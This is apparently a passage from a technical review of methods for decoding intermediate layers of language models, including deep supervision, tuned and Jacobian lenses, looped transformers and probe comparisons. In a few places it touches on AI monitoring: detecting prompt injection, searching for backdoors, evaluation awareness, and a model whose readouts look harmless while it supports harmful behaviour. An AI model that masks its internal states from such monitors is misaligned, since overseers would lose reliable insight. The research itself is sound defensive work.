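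A tuned lens also makes middle layers readable, but it requires training extra maps and trusting them. Each map is trained to match the model's final prediction. Barez and colleagues warn that the lens may therefore give predictions that resemble the final output and obscure intermediate steps. They cite evidence from Gurnee and colleagues that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does. With deep supervision, researchers can decode middle layers directly through the model's own output head, without an extra map.

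*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* makes a general case for building readability into a model, because researchers must train, choose and keep validating a dictionary of features made afterwards. Its model has units with values between 0 and 1 that combine as "A and B" or "A and not B". The output head still could not decode what these units wrote in the middle layers, so the paper used a tuned lens to translate it. Simpler components alone did not give the layers a common vocabulary, which deep supervision is meant to provide.

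Zhu and colleagues make the boldest claim for direct supervision. They argue that decoding Ouro's state after any loop gives a "faithful snapshot" of what the model currently represents, because the loss supervises the state after every loop. They call a thinking process faithful if its steps are correct and changing an intermediate state would change the answer accordingly.

Zhu and colleagues tested this indirectly on 1,000 pairs of Quora questions, where the model had to judge whether the two questions meant the same thing. Only 36.1% of the answers after the second loop matched those after the fourth. They conclude that the later loops revise the answer rather than justify one the model had already chosen. This result is compatible with faithful readouts but does not establish them, because the test did not change any hidden states. With only two possible answers, coin flips would agree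 more often than 36.1% of the time, so the loops may lean towards opposite answers. The low agreement also fits poorly with their proposal to run safety checks on an early loop's output as a reliable stand-in for the final one.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training through the output head can make intermediate reasoning readable. Its model, LOTUS, solves maths problems by updating a set of placeholder positions over several loops instead of writing out its reasoning. One loss trains the model so that, after the last loop, the head decodes the tokens of a worked solution from those positions. A second loss trains the model to produce the final answer, which it generates from the hidden states without reading the decoded steps.

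The trained head recovers most of the tokens in the reference solutions. It also gives some probability to valid alternative steps that were not in the training data, which suggests the states hold more than a memorised solution. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter LOTUS model scored within one point of a model that writes out its reasoning. Fan and colleagues conclude that its hidden states are interpretable. However, they trained LOTUS on the reasoning steps themselves, whereas deep supervision usually trains each layer only on the next token.

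### A permanent readout

Researchers usually apply a lens to a trained model for a particular study. Tong and Yu suggest instead making the readout a permanent part of the model, so that one or more heads decode selected layers while the model runs. Their proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments.

By design, nothing the heads decode goes back into the model. Every layer receives the same input as it would without them, so the final output stays the same. In a written chain of thought, by contrast, each word the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next word. Tong and Yu compare their readout to subtitles, which an editor can change without changing the film.

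They suggest that such a readout could warn of a harmful or false conclusion before the model writes it. A sudden disagreement between neighbouring layers might mark a place worth examining. They recommend displaying several candidate tokens, because showing only the top one leaves out competing possibilities, and decoding the difference between successive states to find what changed. In a looped transformer, a stable readout might help decide when to stop looping, and continued oscillation might trigger an alert. They call the stopping rule a hypothesis that needs testing.

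Tong and Yu acknowledge that the readout omits information that the vocabulary expresses poorly, and that a concept's appearance in it does not show that the concept caused the output. They warn of a "white-box illusion", in which people mistake a fluent readout for a full understanding of the model. A model might also learn internal states that look harmless in the readout but still support harmful behaviour. Because the readout adds computation, they consider constant use unrealistic for many systems and suggest switching it on for training, debugging or audits.

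The read-only rule applies while the model is running, whereas deep supervision uses the readout's loss to change the layers during training. Tong and Yu prefer to train the readout with the rest of the model frozen and to validate it before using it as a training signal. If the readout and the model are trained together, they may adapt to each other in ways that improve the measured score without improving the behaviour. Tong and Yu raise this concern about reinforcement learning, but it could also apply to deeply supervised models.

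### Eight looped models, read after every loop

Looped transformers are a practical way to test this kind of monitoring because every iteration ends at the same place in the network. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) decoded every iteration of eight such models through each model's own output path, without training probes.

Four of the eight are Ouro models, which were pretrained with a prediction loss after every loop. Two of these, called Thinking, were trained further for reasoning. Huginn has a loss only after its last pass. Olszowiec and colleagues describe Rec-OLMo and Parcae as trained, like Huginn, with a random number of iterations. LoopUS is a converted version of Qwen3-1.7B that learned when to stop, but they don't say whether it had a loss at each iteration.

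For every token in the models' answers, they measured the decision iteration, which is defined like the decision layer but counts iterations. The prompts were maths problems, simple arithmetic, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. In six models, 76–89% of the tokens settled at the first iteration. The table gives these shares and the accuracy of next-token predictions on the prompts.

| Model | Layers before the first readout | Answer tokens settled at the first iteration | Prompt accuracy: first, best and last iteration |
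|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 80% | 53.4%, 60.5%, 58.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 24 | 76% | 48.4%, 50.5%, 46.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 89% | 56.1%, 60.4%, 60.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 48 | 85% | 47.6%, 48.6%, 45.2% |
| Parcae | 24 | 88% | 36.8%, 40.4%, 40.2% |
| Rec-OLMo | 14 | 88% | 43.7%, 45.5%, 45.3% |
| LoopUS | 28 | 33% | 24.0%, 42.1%, 42.0% |
| Huginn | 8 | 33% | 45.4%, 62.2%, 62.0% |

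In LoopUS, 96% of tokens had settled by the second iteration. Huginn's tokens settled gradually, taking 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations to reach 90%.

However, a single iteration can span many layers. Ouro's first readout comes after 24 or 48 layers, as many as some complete models have, so a token that settles there has not settled at an early layer. Huginn's first readout comes after only 8 layers, including those before and after the loop, which may be one reason its tokens seem to settle slowly. The number of layers cannot be the only reason, because most of Rec-OLMo's tokens settle after 14 layers and few of LoopUS's settle after 28. Supervision at every loop probably isn't the main cause of early settling, since Parcae and Rec-OLMo settled about as many tokens at the first iteration as the Ouro models did.

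Later iterations sometimes made predictions worse. The two original Ouro models predicted the prompts best at the third or fourth iteration and then declined, but they were trained with four iterations and Olszowiec and colleagues ran them for six. The Thinking models did best at the first or second iteration on most datasets. In the smaller Thinking model, looping changed predictions from right to wrong for 9.1% of the prompt tokens and from wrong to right for 7.0%.

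These accuracies measure how well a model predicts the wording of a question, not how well it answers. Zhu and colleagues found that the same Ouro-1.4B-Thinking solved 2.2% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level science problems, with one loop and 71.6% with four. This is compatible with most tokens settling at the first loop, as 83% of this model's tokens did on maths problems. One wrong token can ruin a solution, and if tokens settled independently, all the tokens in a 20-token passage would settle at the first loop only about 2% of the time.

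Decision depth was also a poor guide to difficulty. In every model, the average number of times a token's top prediction changed differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of maths problems. The only clear increase was for Huginn on arithmetic, from 1.3 to 1.7 changes per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three. This weakens the claim that the measure shows how much depth an input needs, although an average over a whole answer can hide a few hard tokens among many easy ones.

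Looking only at the top token also misses much of what the loop does. In the six models whose top token settled early, 73–88% of the total change in the predicted distribution, measured by KL divergence between successive iterations, came after that point.

### From timing to mechanism

One objection is that these findings describe when an answer appears, not how the model computed it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that its own layer-by-layer readouts measure how accessible a prediction is rather than a layer's causal importance.

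Supporters can reply that knowing the layer at which the answer becomes the top prediction helps researchers decide where to look. A 32-layer model reading a 100-token prompt has 3,200 hidden states that a researcher could change one at a time. If the answer becomes the top prediction somewhere in layers 18 to 20, the 300 states in those layers are a sensible place to start.

Olszowiec and colleagues found a lead of this kind in prompts that state the answer before asking the question. At the first iteration, Ouro-1.4B's attention to the answer was below what an even spread would give. By the third iteration, it had risen sixteenfold, to about twice the even share, so the second and third iterations are natural places to study how the model retrieves the answer. In all eight models, the attention heads they examined also kept much the same roles throughout the loop, so researchers may not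 need to re-identify each head's role at every iteration.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* uses readouts as a starting point for causal interventions. The researchers decoded their graph-following models after each loop and found that some runs advanced by one link per loop and others by two. They used these readouts to choose three models that took both kinds of step, then trained small linear layers that changed the state entering a loop so that the next step covered either one link or two.

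Copying the attention patterns from a two-link run into a one-link run raised the share of two-link answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying them in the other direction raised the share of one-link answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Attention therefore helps select which step the model takes, a conclusion the readouts alone could not have supported. But these three models were trained with a loss only after their last loop, so the example supports using readouts to guide a search and does not show that such a search requires deep supervision.

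Information can also appear in the readout later than the layer that computed it, which can lead a researcher to start at the wrong layer. In the Mount Fuji example, layer 1 might already have identified Japan and stored it in directions that the head cannot read. The readout would first change at layer 2, and a researcher who started there would have to work backwards to find where the information came from.

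## The case for reading ordinary models after training

Researchers can leave a trained model unchanged and translate each hidden state before applying the output head. If the translation is good enough, there is little reason to add extra training losses or risk worse final answers. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both translate hidden states this way, but they often give different words for the same state because they serve different purposes.

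### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It gives each layer a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ, which together make an affine map, and the readout is

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)).

The matrix can rotate and stretch the hidden state into the last layer's coordinates. The vector makes up for whatever the later layers add on average, which the logit lens leaves out. Training starts from the logit lens, with Aₗ as the identity and bₗ as zero, and repeats four steps:

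1. Run the frozen model on some text, recording every layer's hidden states and the final distributions.
2. Apply each layer's map and then the output head to get that layer's readout.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the final distribution and the readout.
4. Adjust Aₗ and bₗ to reduce it, leaving the model's own weights alone.

Each map is trained to match the model's output rather than the next word in the text, so it isn't rewarded for predicting the text better than the model does. Belrose and colleagues trained the maps for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. A full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. For a model with Llama-3 8B's width and vocabulary, each map has about 17 million parameters, whereas a separate output head would have 525 million.

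The models in these experiments had up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and was far less biased towards particular words. It also gave sensible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed.

A map that predicts well might still rely on patterns that don't affect the model's output. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's readout most, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and measured how much its output changed. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. The lens therefore depends on features that the model uses, but the model may compute the lens's answer from those features only in later layers.

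They also used the sequence of readouts to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. However, a simpler method, which measured how unusual the middle layer's hidden state was, did at least as well on every task but one.

### Trained lenses for larger models

The size of each map grows with the square of the model's width. For Llama 3.1 405B, 126 maps would contain 33.8 billion numbers. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce this by restricting the matrix to

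Aₗ = I + s · BₗCₗ,

where Bₗ has *d* rows and r columns, Cₗ has r rows and *d* columns, and s is a fixed scale. With r = 64, the 126 maps need only 266 million numbers. On GPT-2, this restriction raised the average KL divergence from the final output slightly, from 0.543 to 0.600.

Comparing the two distributions on only part of the vocabulary saves memory. On GPT-2, using the 512 most probable tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.8 gigabytes, but the average divergence in the first four layers rose from 1.02 to 1.63. Using the top 256 tokens and a random sample of 256 others took 8.2 gigabytes and kept that divergence at 1.06.

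These savings allowed Pettyjohn and colleagues to train 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, covering the attention and feedforward parts of each layer as well as the residual stream. They ran only eight training steps on the 405-billion-parameter model, which shows that the training fits on existing hardware but not that it would produce a useful lens.

One experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model tested whether a behaviour is easiest to change where it is easiest to read. It measured how strongly toxic words appeared in the readouts of six kinds of component, then modified each kind to try to reduce toxicity. The outputs of the feedforward networks had the weakest toxic readout, yet modifying them reduced toxicity the most. Modifying the same networks' inputs, where the toxic readout was strong, made the text more toxic. Across the six kinds, the rank correlation between readout strength and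 reduction in toxicity was −0.43. A researcher who had chosen where to intervene by readout strength would have missed the most effective component, though six points are too few to establish a general rule.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They calculate how small changes in a hidden state affect the last layer, instead of training a map to match the output.

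The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i in the last hidden state changes when number j in the earlier one changes. Within a single token position, it is the product (I + J_L) … (I + Jₗ₊₂)(I + Jₗ₊₁) of the same derivatives that carry the gradient back through the layers during training. A hidden state also affects later positions through attention, so the lens includes those effects:

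Mₗ = average of ∂h_L,t′ / ∂hₗ,t.

The average runs over many prompts, over every position t in a prompt, and over every position t′ from t onwards. The readout is

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(Mₗhₗ)),

which becomes the logit lens if Mₗ is the identity.

To estimate Mₗ, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on a prompt and made one backward pass for each of the *d* numbers in the last hidden state. Each pass gives one row of every layer's matrix. They averaged the results over positions and prompts. They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, although a lens made from ten passages already did better than the logit and tuned lenses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they used the second-to-last layer as the endpoint because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

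In a single prompt, the derivatives depend on both what the hidden state represents and how the model uses it there. Averaging over many contexts is meant to isolate the words the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

These words can include steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the number 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the network, 42 followed at about 79%, and the answer, 49, came in the final layers. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and then to the rest of the word.

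### Swapping one concept for another

Researchers can also use the lens to change hidden states. Row i of U·Mₗ is a direction at layer l that tends to raise the score of token i. Barez and colleagues consider these directions an advantage over the logit and tuned lenses, which researchers mainly use for reading hidden states.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers contains "spider". Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the hidden states contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of each state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

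Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the spider first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the animal swap had worked only because the "spider" direction happened to contain some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment tested how much of the model's own representation the lens captures. For each unspoken step, the researchers averaged hidden states from other prompts that implied the same concept, without using the lens. They then split this average vector into a part made from 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part usually accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but in these tasks it had most of the effect on the answer. Swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so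 on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant lens directions at their original values.

A word can appear in the readout during a task that doesn't depend on it. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language it named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Because "Spanish" appeared in the readout for all four tasks, only the swap could show which ones depended on it.

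### The final answer or the steps towards it

The rotated two-layer example shows how the aims of the two lenses differ. The output head on its own decodes the first hidden state, (0, 1), as B and the final state, (2, 0), as A. The second layer could turn the first state into the final one in at least two ways.

| What the second layer does | Tuned lens at layer 1 | Jacobian lens at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
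| Adds (2, −1) to any state | A, 0.87 | B, 0.67 |
| Turns any state (x, y) into (2y, −2x) | A, 0.87 | A, 0.87 |

A fully trained tuned lens reproduces the final prediction in both cases. In the first case, it does so by learning (2, −1) as its vector bₗ. The Jacobian lens leaves out that constant, because the derivative of a constant is zero, and gives B. This is wrong as a forecast of the output but right about the first state's contribution. Without that state, the final state would be (2, −1), so B's score would be lower by 1 and A's would be the same. In the second case, the later layer turns the first state into evidence for A, and both lenses give A.

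Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar difference in real models. On a prompt whose answer was "red", the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" at a lower rank in some layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but its readouts in the first 58% of the network were meaningless fragments.

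They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, including arithmetic, translation, spelling mistakes and rhymes. The Jacobian lens recovered the concepts best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall and recovered almost nothing on two sets, in which the next token was only a full stop or a line break. On the prompts that required two facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate step changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the other lenses' directions.

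When they measured agreement with the model's next-token prediction instead, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. In the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the bias bₗ, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens was therefore predicting common words in those layers and hardly using the hidden state.

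*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains why the two kinds of map differ. Its author, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic published. A trained map learns what usually appears at the last layer when a concept is present earlier, so it also picks up associations that later layers have yet to compute. A map based on derivatives measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation.

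The same argument counts against deep supervision as a way to find intermediate steps. Like training a tuned lens, applying a next-token loss at an early layer rewards a good prediction, not a record of how the model reaches it. In the Mount Fuji example, such a loss does not reward the early layer for making "Japan" readable. A Jacobian lens on an ordinary model could show "Japan" if the model represents it in a form that usually makes the word more likely later. Gurnee and colleagues compared readouts only on ordinary models, not deeply supervised ones, so their results support this argument indirectly.

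### Replications and failures

Nanda accepts that the models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the Jacobian lens gives useful, though imperfect, access to it. But Nanda expects many false positives, and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

Nanda and two colleagues tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens made from 25 passages. They reproduced the results on translation and spelling mistakes, and found a weak effect when they swapped concepts that the model was about to name. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks this could be because the replication had mistakes or the model was less capable. On questions that required two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were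 too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related in a simple way. If so, the model could find the answer without a separate intermediate step, and this part of the replication is inconclusive.

An independent test on GPT-2 gave clearer evidence against the Jacobian lens. It used Jacobian lenses made from 30 passages, and later from 150, and compared how highly they and the logit lens ranked the model's eventual top token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter model. In the 355-million-parameter model, it did better at 22 of 23 layers and nearly tied at the other. The Jacobian lens also gave lower probabilities than the logit lens to the words that came one to five positions later.

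The next-token result is unsurprising because Gurnee and colleagues had found the same weakness in Claude. The result for later words is stronger evidence against the lens, which is supposed to include a state's effect on later positions. But the words a state makes more likely on average need not be the ones that follow in a particular passage. The test also did not cover unspoken intermediate steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The test is good evidence that the Jacobian lens predicts text poorly in small models, but little evidence of how well it serves the purpose for which Gurnee and colleagues recommend it.

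Model size may also matter. Another independent replication tested four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reproduced five of six main findings, most clearly in the largest model.

A more practical difficulty is knowing which words to look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether readouts at the start of a model's reply can predict whether the reply will contain a marker that reveals a hidden state known to the researchers. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random reply with the marker above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The median score over four sets of prompts was 0.531 with Anthropic's original readout and 0.717 with a longer list of words, though scores for individual sets with the longer list ranged from 0.516 to 0.821. The hidden states and the lens were the same, so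 most of the difference came from the researchers' choice of words.

A readout can correctly decode information at a position where the model doesn't use it. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a tool for reading and editing hidden states, describes a question that requires two facts. The intermediate answer was readable at two token positions, but edits showed that the model used it at only one.

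Two mathematical studies examine which directions the average derivative favours. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the lens preferentially finds directions along which small changes grow coherently as they pass through the later layers. The effects of other directions can cancel out in the average. For example, if a direction raises the score of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero, so the lens would miss it even though it changes the score in every context.

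*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) interprets the readout as an approximate average of the readouts expected at later positions. The paper separates the readout into predictions about the next few tokens and a small number of broader concepts. A modified lens based on this separation recovered the correct intermediate concepts more often than the original lens. Some of the original lens's errors may therefore come from how researchers calculate the average, and better methods could remove them.

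### Light heads on a frozen model

*AdaDecode* is a compromise: it trains small heads on a frozen model, but uses their predictions while the model is running. Each head multiplies the hidden state by a *d* × *d* matrix and then applies the model's own unembedding. Training minimises the KL divergence from the final output, so each head is close to a tuned lens without the vector bₗ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the heads have 48 million parameters in total, whereas LayerSkip retrains all 8 billion of the model's parameters.

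When a head gives a token a probability above a chosen threshold, the program accepts the token provisionally and starts work on the next one. It runs the remaining layers later, for several tokens at once, which uses the processor more efficiently than running them one token at a time. It then keeps each early token with probability

min(1, p_L / pₗ),

where p_L and pₗ are the probabilities that the last layer and the early head gave it. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p_L − pₗ) over the vocabulary. The final text then follows the same distribution as it would without the early heads.

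With a threshold of 0.85, the program rejected only about 6% of the early predictions, and text generation was up to 1.73 times as fast. This weakens one practical argument for deep supervision, because a model can produce many tokens early without any change to its layers. For interpretation, though, the heads probably share the tuned lens's tendency to skip intermediate steps.

### Studying the model that people use

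Deep supervision makes a model readable by changing its weights, so researchers who use the readouts are studying the changed model. LayerSkip's version of Llama 3 8B, for example, answers test questions less accurately than the original and may differ in less visible ways too. A lens leaves the weights unchanged, so what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies directly to a model already in public use. A developer could avoid this mismatch by using deep supervision from the start and releasing the resulting model, but that doesn't help anyone who needs to examine an existing model trained without it, for example after the model has done something unexpected.

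Researchers can also use lenses to compare versions of a model. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On ordinary text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of conversations there was no significant difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares readouts before and after fine-tuning to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. If the fine-tuning included deep supervision, researchers could not easily tell whether a difference came from the new behaviour or from the extra losses.

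These methods do require access to the model's hidden states and weights, and the Jacobian lens also requires running backward passes. Nanda's team did this on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and four short passages took about an hour on eight H200 processors.

Both lenses also depend on one fixed map per layer being reasonably accurate in every context, although the later layers respond differently to different inputs. A map fitted to ordinary web text may be less accurate on the unusual prompts that matter most in a safety investigation. Both lenses are also limited to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", which appears in the readout as two separate words that a reader has to put together.

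The largest remaining gap is in roughly the first third of Claude's layers, where the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they do contain such content but the average derivative fails to translate it over so many layers. Deep supervision could make the output head give sensible predictions there, but the training would change those layers, so the result would not show what they contained before.

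## The case that a readable prediction does not explain the computation

Deep supervision makes layers decodable, but the decoded predictions may not explain how a model reaches its answer, for three reasons. A next-token loss rewards a layer for predicting the next token, not for representing intermediate steps. The output head may miss much of what a hidden state contains, and later layers may not use what the head decodes. Artificial tasks are good for testing these arguments because researchers know the correct intermediate steps and can look for them inside the model.

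### Forecasts and steps

In the Mount Fuji example, a next-token loss rewards an early layer for predicting "Tokyo" but not for the intermediate step, "Japan". The tuned lens similarly tends to skip ahead to the final answer. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a looped model that carries out several reasoning steps for each token it writes. The paper conjectures that a model may have difficulty learning the intermediate steps from pretraining alone, because next-token prediction doesn't supervise them.

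*Inside the Loop* used a task with steps of this kind, called permutation traversal. The prompt lists, in random order, the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. Suppose the links lead from 3 to 11, then to 6, 2 and 9. The correct answer for four hops from 3 is 9. Every layer with a next-token loss is trained to predict 9, and never the intermediate nodes 11, 6 or 2.

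The study's main models had a prediction loss only at the last layer. One variant, an ordinary 32-layer transformer, also had next-token losses at layers 8, 16 and 24, computed through the shared output head and given a total weight of 0.3. The layers in between had no target of their own, as in Ouro, which applies losses only at the end of each loop.

Two of five runs of this variant learned the task, compared with none of five without the extra losses at the same learning rate. The intermediate nodes did not vanish, as they might have if the losses had taught early layers only to forecast the answer. In the more accurate of the two, linear probes first found the three intermediate nodes of a four-hop path at layers 10, 17 and 22, and the answer at layer 24. When the model learned the task without the extra losses, at a lower learning rate, nearly all of these nodes appeared only from layer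 25 onwards.

The mixture of questions may explain this. Training included paths of every length from 1 to 15 hops, so layer 8 could lower its loss by answering the short questions, and the answer to a one-hop question is also the first step of a four-hop one. The experiment shows that a model trained with next-token losses at intermediate layers can still compute intermediate steps. The evidence for this variant comes from probes, so it doesn't establish whether the output head could read those steps.

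In some models, the output head can decode the intermediate steps without any intermediate loss. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), Liang, Jin and Pan trained small looped transformers to start at one entity in a graph and follow a list of relations to another, with a loss only on the final answer. In one of the two designs they studied, the head decoded the next entity at the answer position after each loop with 100% accuracy, even on questions with 14 relations, though the training questions had at most 11.

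The model also used these entities. Liang and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the state from another question, which contained a different entity, and left the list of relations unchanged. At the 14th relation, the model applied that relation to the new entity in 95.2% of the cases where this would change the result. Every entity on the path could be the answer to a shorter question, which may be why the head could decode it. "Japan" does not have this role in a question about a capital, so a loss on the answer gives less reason to expect "Japan" in the readout.

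Sometimes the expected steps are missing because the model does not need to compute them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied latent chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons through a series of hidden vectors instead of written words. A small transformer received a list of numbers. At each step it had to multiply the running result by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. It had six latent steps before answering.

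The training method, CODI, uses one network in two roles. As a teacher, it learns to write out every step. As a student, it learns to give the final answer after the latent steps and to match the teacher's hidden states just before the answer. The student's prediction loss therefore covers only the final answer, but the written steps also train the same weights.

The head could decode the intermediate results from the latent steps when there were two or three multiplications, but with four or more it could decode only the last one or two, and probes did no better. The arithmetic helps explain why. If the next number is 10, the result must be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, whatever the previous result was, so most of the information about the earlier steps is lost. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers preserve all of it. In a long list, an average of fewer than one step follows the last multiplier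 that loses information, so a model can often predict the answer from the last few numbers and a rough summary of the rest.

When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number instead, such as 41, every step preserved all the information. The model's accuracy fell sharply, and the late results also disappeared from the readouts. A model therefore doesn't always take the steps a person would, and a researcher who fails to find those steps can't assume that the readout is faulty. Liang and colleagues also found that looped models gave correct answers on compressible tasks of this kind without clear traces of the earlier intermediate values.

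### What the head does not read

The two-layer example can show how decoding two perfectly readable layers can fail to reveal a computation. Suppose each hidden state also has a third number that the output head ignores, so the rows of U become (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (−1, −1, 0) for C. Suppose also that an earlier word determines whether the next token should be A or B, and let c be 1 if the word indicates A and −1 if it indicates B.

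Two models can solve this task in different ways:

- **The storing model** looks up c in its first layer and writes it into the third number, which gives the state (1, 0, c). Its second layer reads c from there and adds (c, 1 − c, 0).
- **The late model** does not look up c in its first layer, whose state is always (1, 0, 0). Its second layer uses attention to find c in the earlier word, and then adds (c, 1 − c, 0).

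After the first layer, the head gives A a probability of 0.67 in both models, whatever c is. After the second layer, it gives a probability of 0.87 to A if c is 1 and to B if c is −1. The two models therefore have identical readouts at both layers on every input. Their losses are then identical however the layers are weighted in the loss, so deep supervision does not push training toward either model.

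A causal intervention distinguishes them. The table shows the result of setting the third number of the first state to −1 when c is 1.

| | Storing model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| First state | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Prediction after layer 1 | A, 0.67 | A, 0.67 |
| Final state | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Final prediction | A, 0.87 | A, 0.87 |
| First state after the change | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
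| Prediction after layer 1 | A, 0.67 | A, 0.67 |
| Final state after the change | (0, 2, −1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Final prediction after the change | B, 0.87 | A, 0.87 |

The third number would have some effect on a real head's readout. A real head normalises the hidden state, so a large third number would shrink the other two and make the readout less confident. But (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) have the same length, so the readout would still not show the sign of c, which determines the answer. A real vocabulary also has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so there may be no direction orthogonal to every row of U. There can still be many directions that barely change the scores.

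*Inside the Loop* compared linear probes with the logit lens on permutation traversal, using looped models trained with a loss only at the last layer. A probe counted as finding a node when its accuracy on new prompts was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. On four-hop questions, probes found every node in four of five runs of a model that applied four layers eight times.

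On eight-hop questions, the lens followed the path in only one run each for models with 4, 8 and 16 loops. In the other runs, it showed only the answer, usually not until the last loop. The longer questions do not explain the difference, because probes on the eight-loop model followed roughly one hop per loop in all three runs examined at this length.

Even where the lens worked, it showed only part of the state. In the successful eight-loop run, the lens decoded the node the model had just reached, with probability rising from 0.53 at the fourth hop to 1.00 at the seventh. It never gave more than 0.10 to nodes the model had already passed, although probes could still find each of them for about two more loops.

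Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the results here, because the probes were linear, those trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 19% accuracy, and probes on an untrained model stayed within a percentage point of chance. The hidden states contained the nodes in a simple form, but the output head mostly did not decode them.

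Another experiment suggests that a list of decoded nodes would not fully explain the computation, even if the head decoded every node. The researchers copied the hidden states that produce the answer from one prompt into another with the same links but a different starting node. In two of three runs, copying after the second loop or later made the model give the first prompt's answer every time. They then repeated this with two prompts that had different links. If the copied states contained only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the second prompt's links. It did so at most 19% of the time in one run and no more than 6% in the other four, about as often as chance. The later loops evidently need something besides the current node, or need the node in a form that depends on the prompt it came from.

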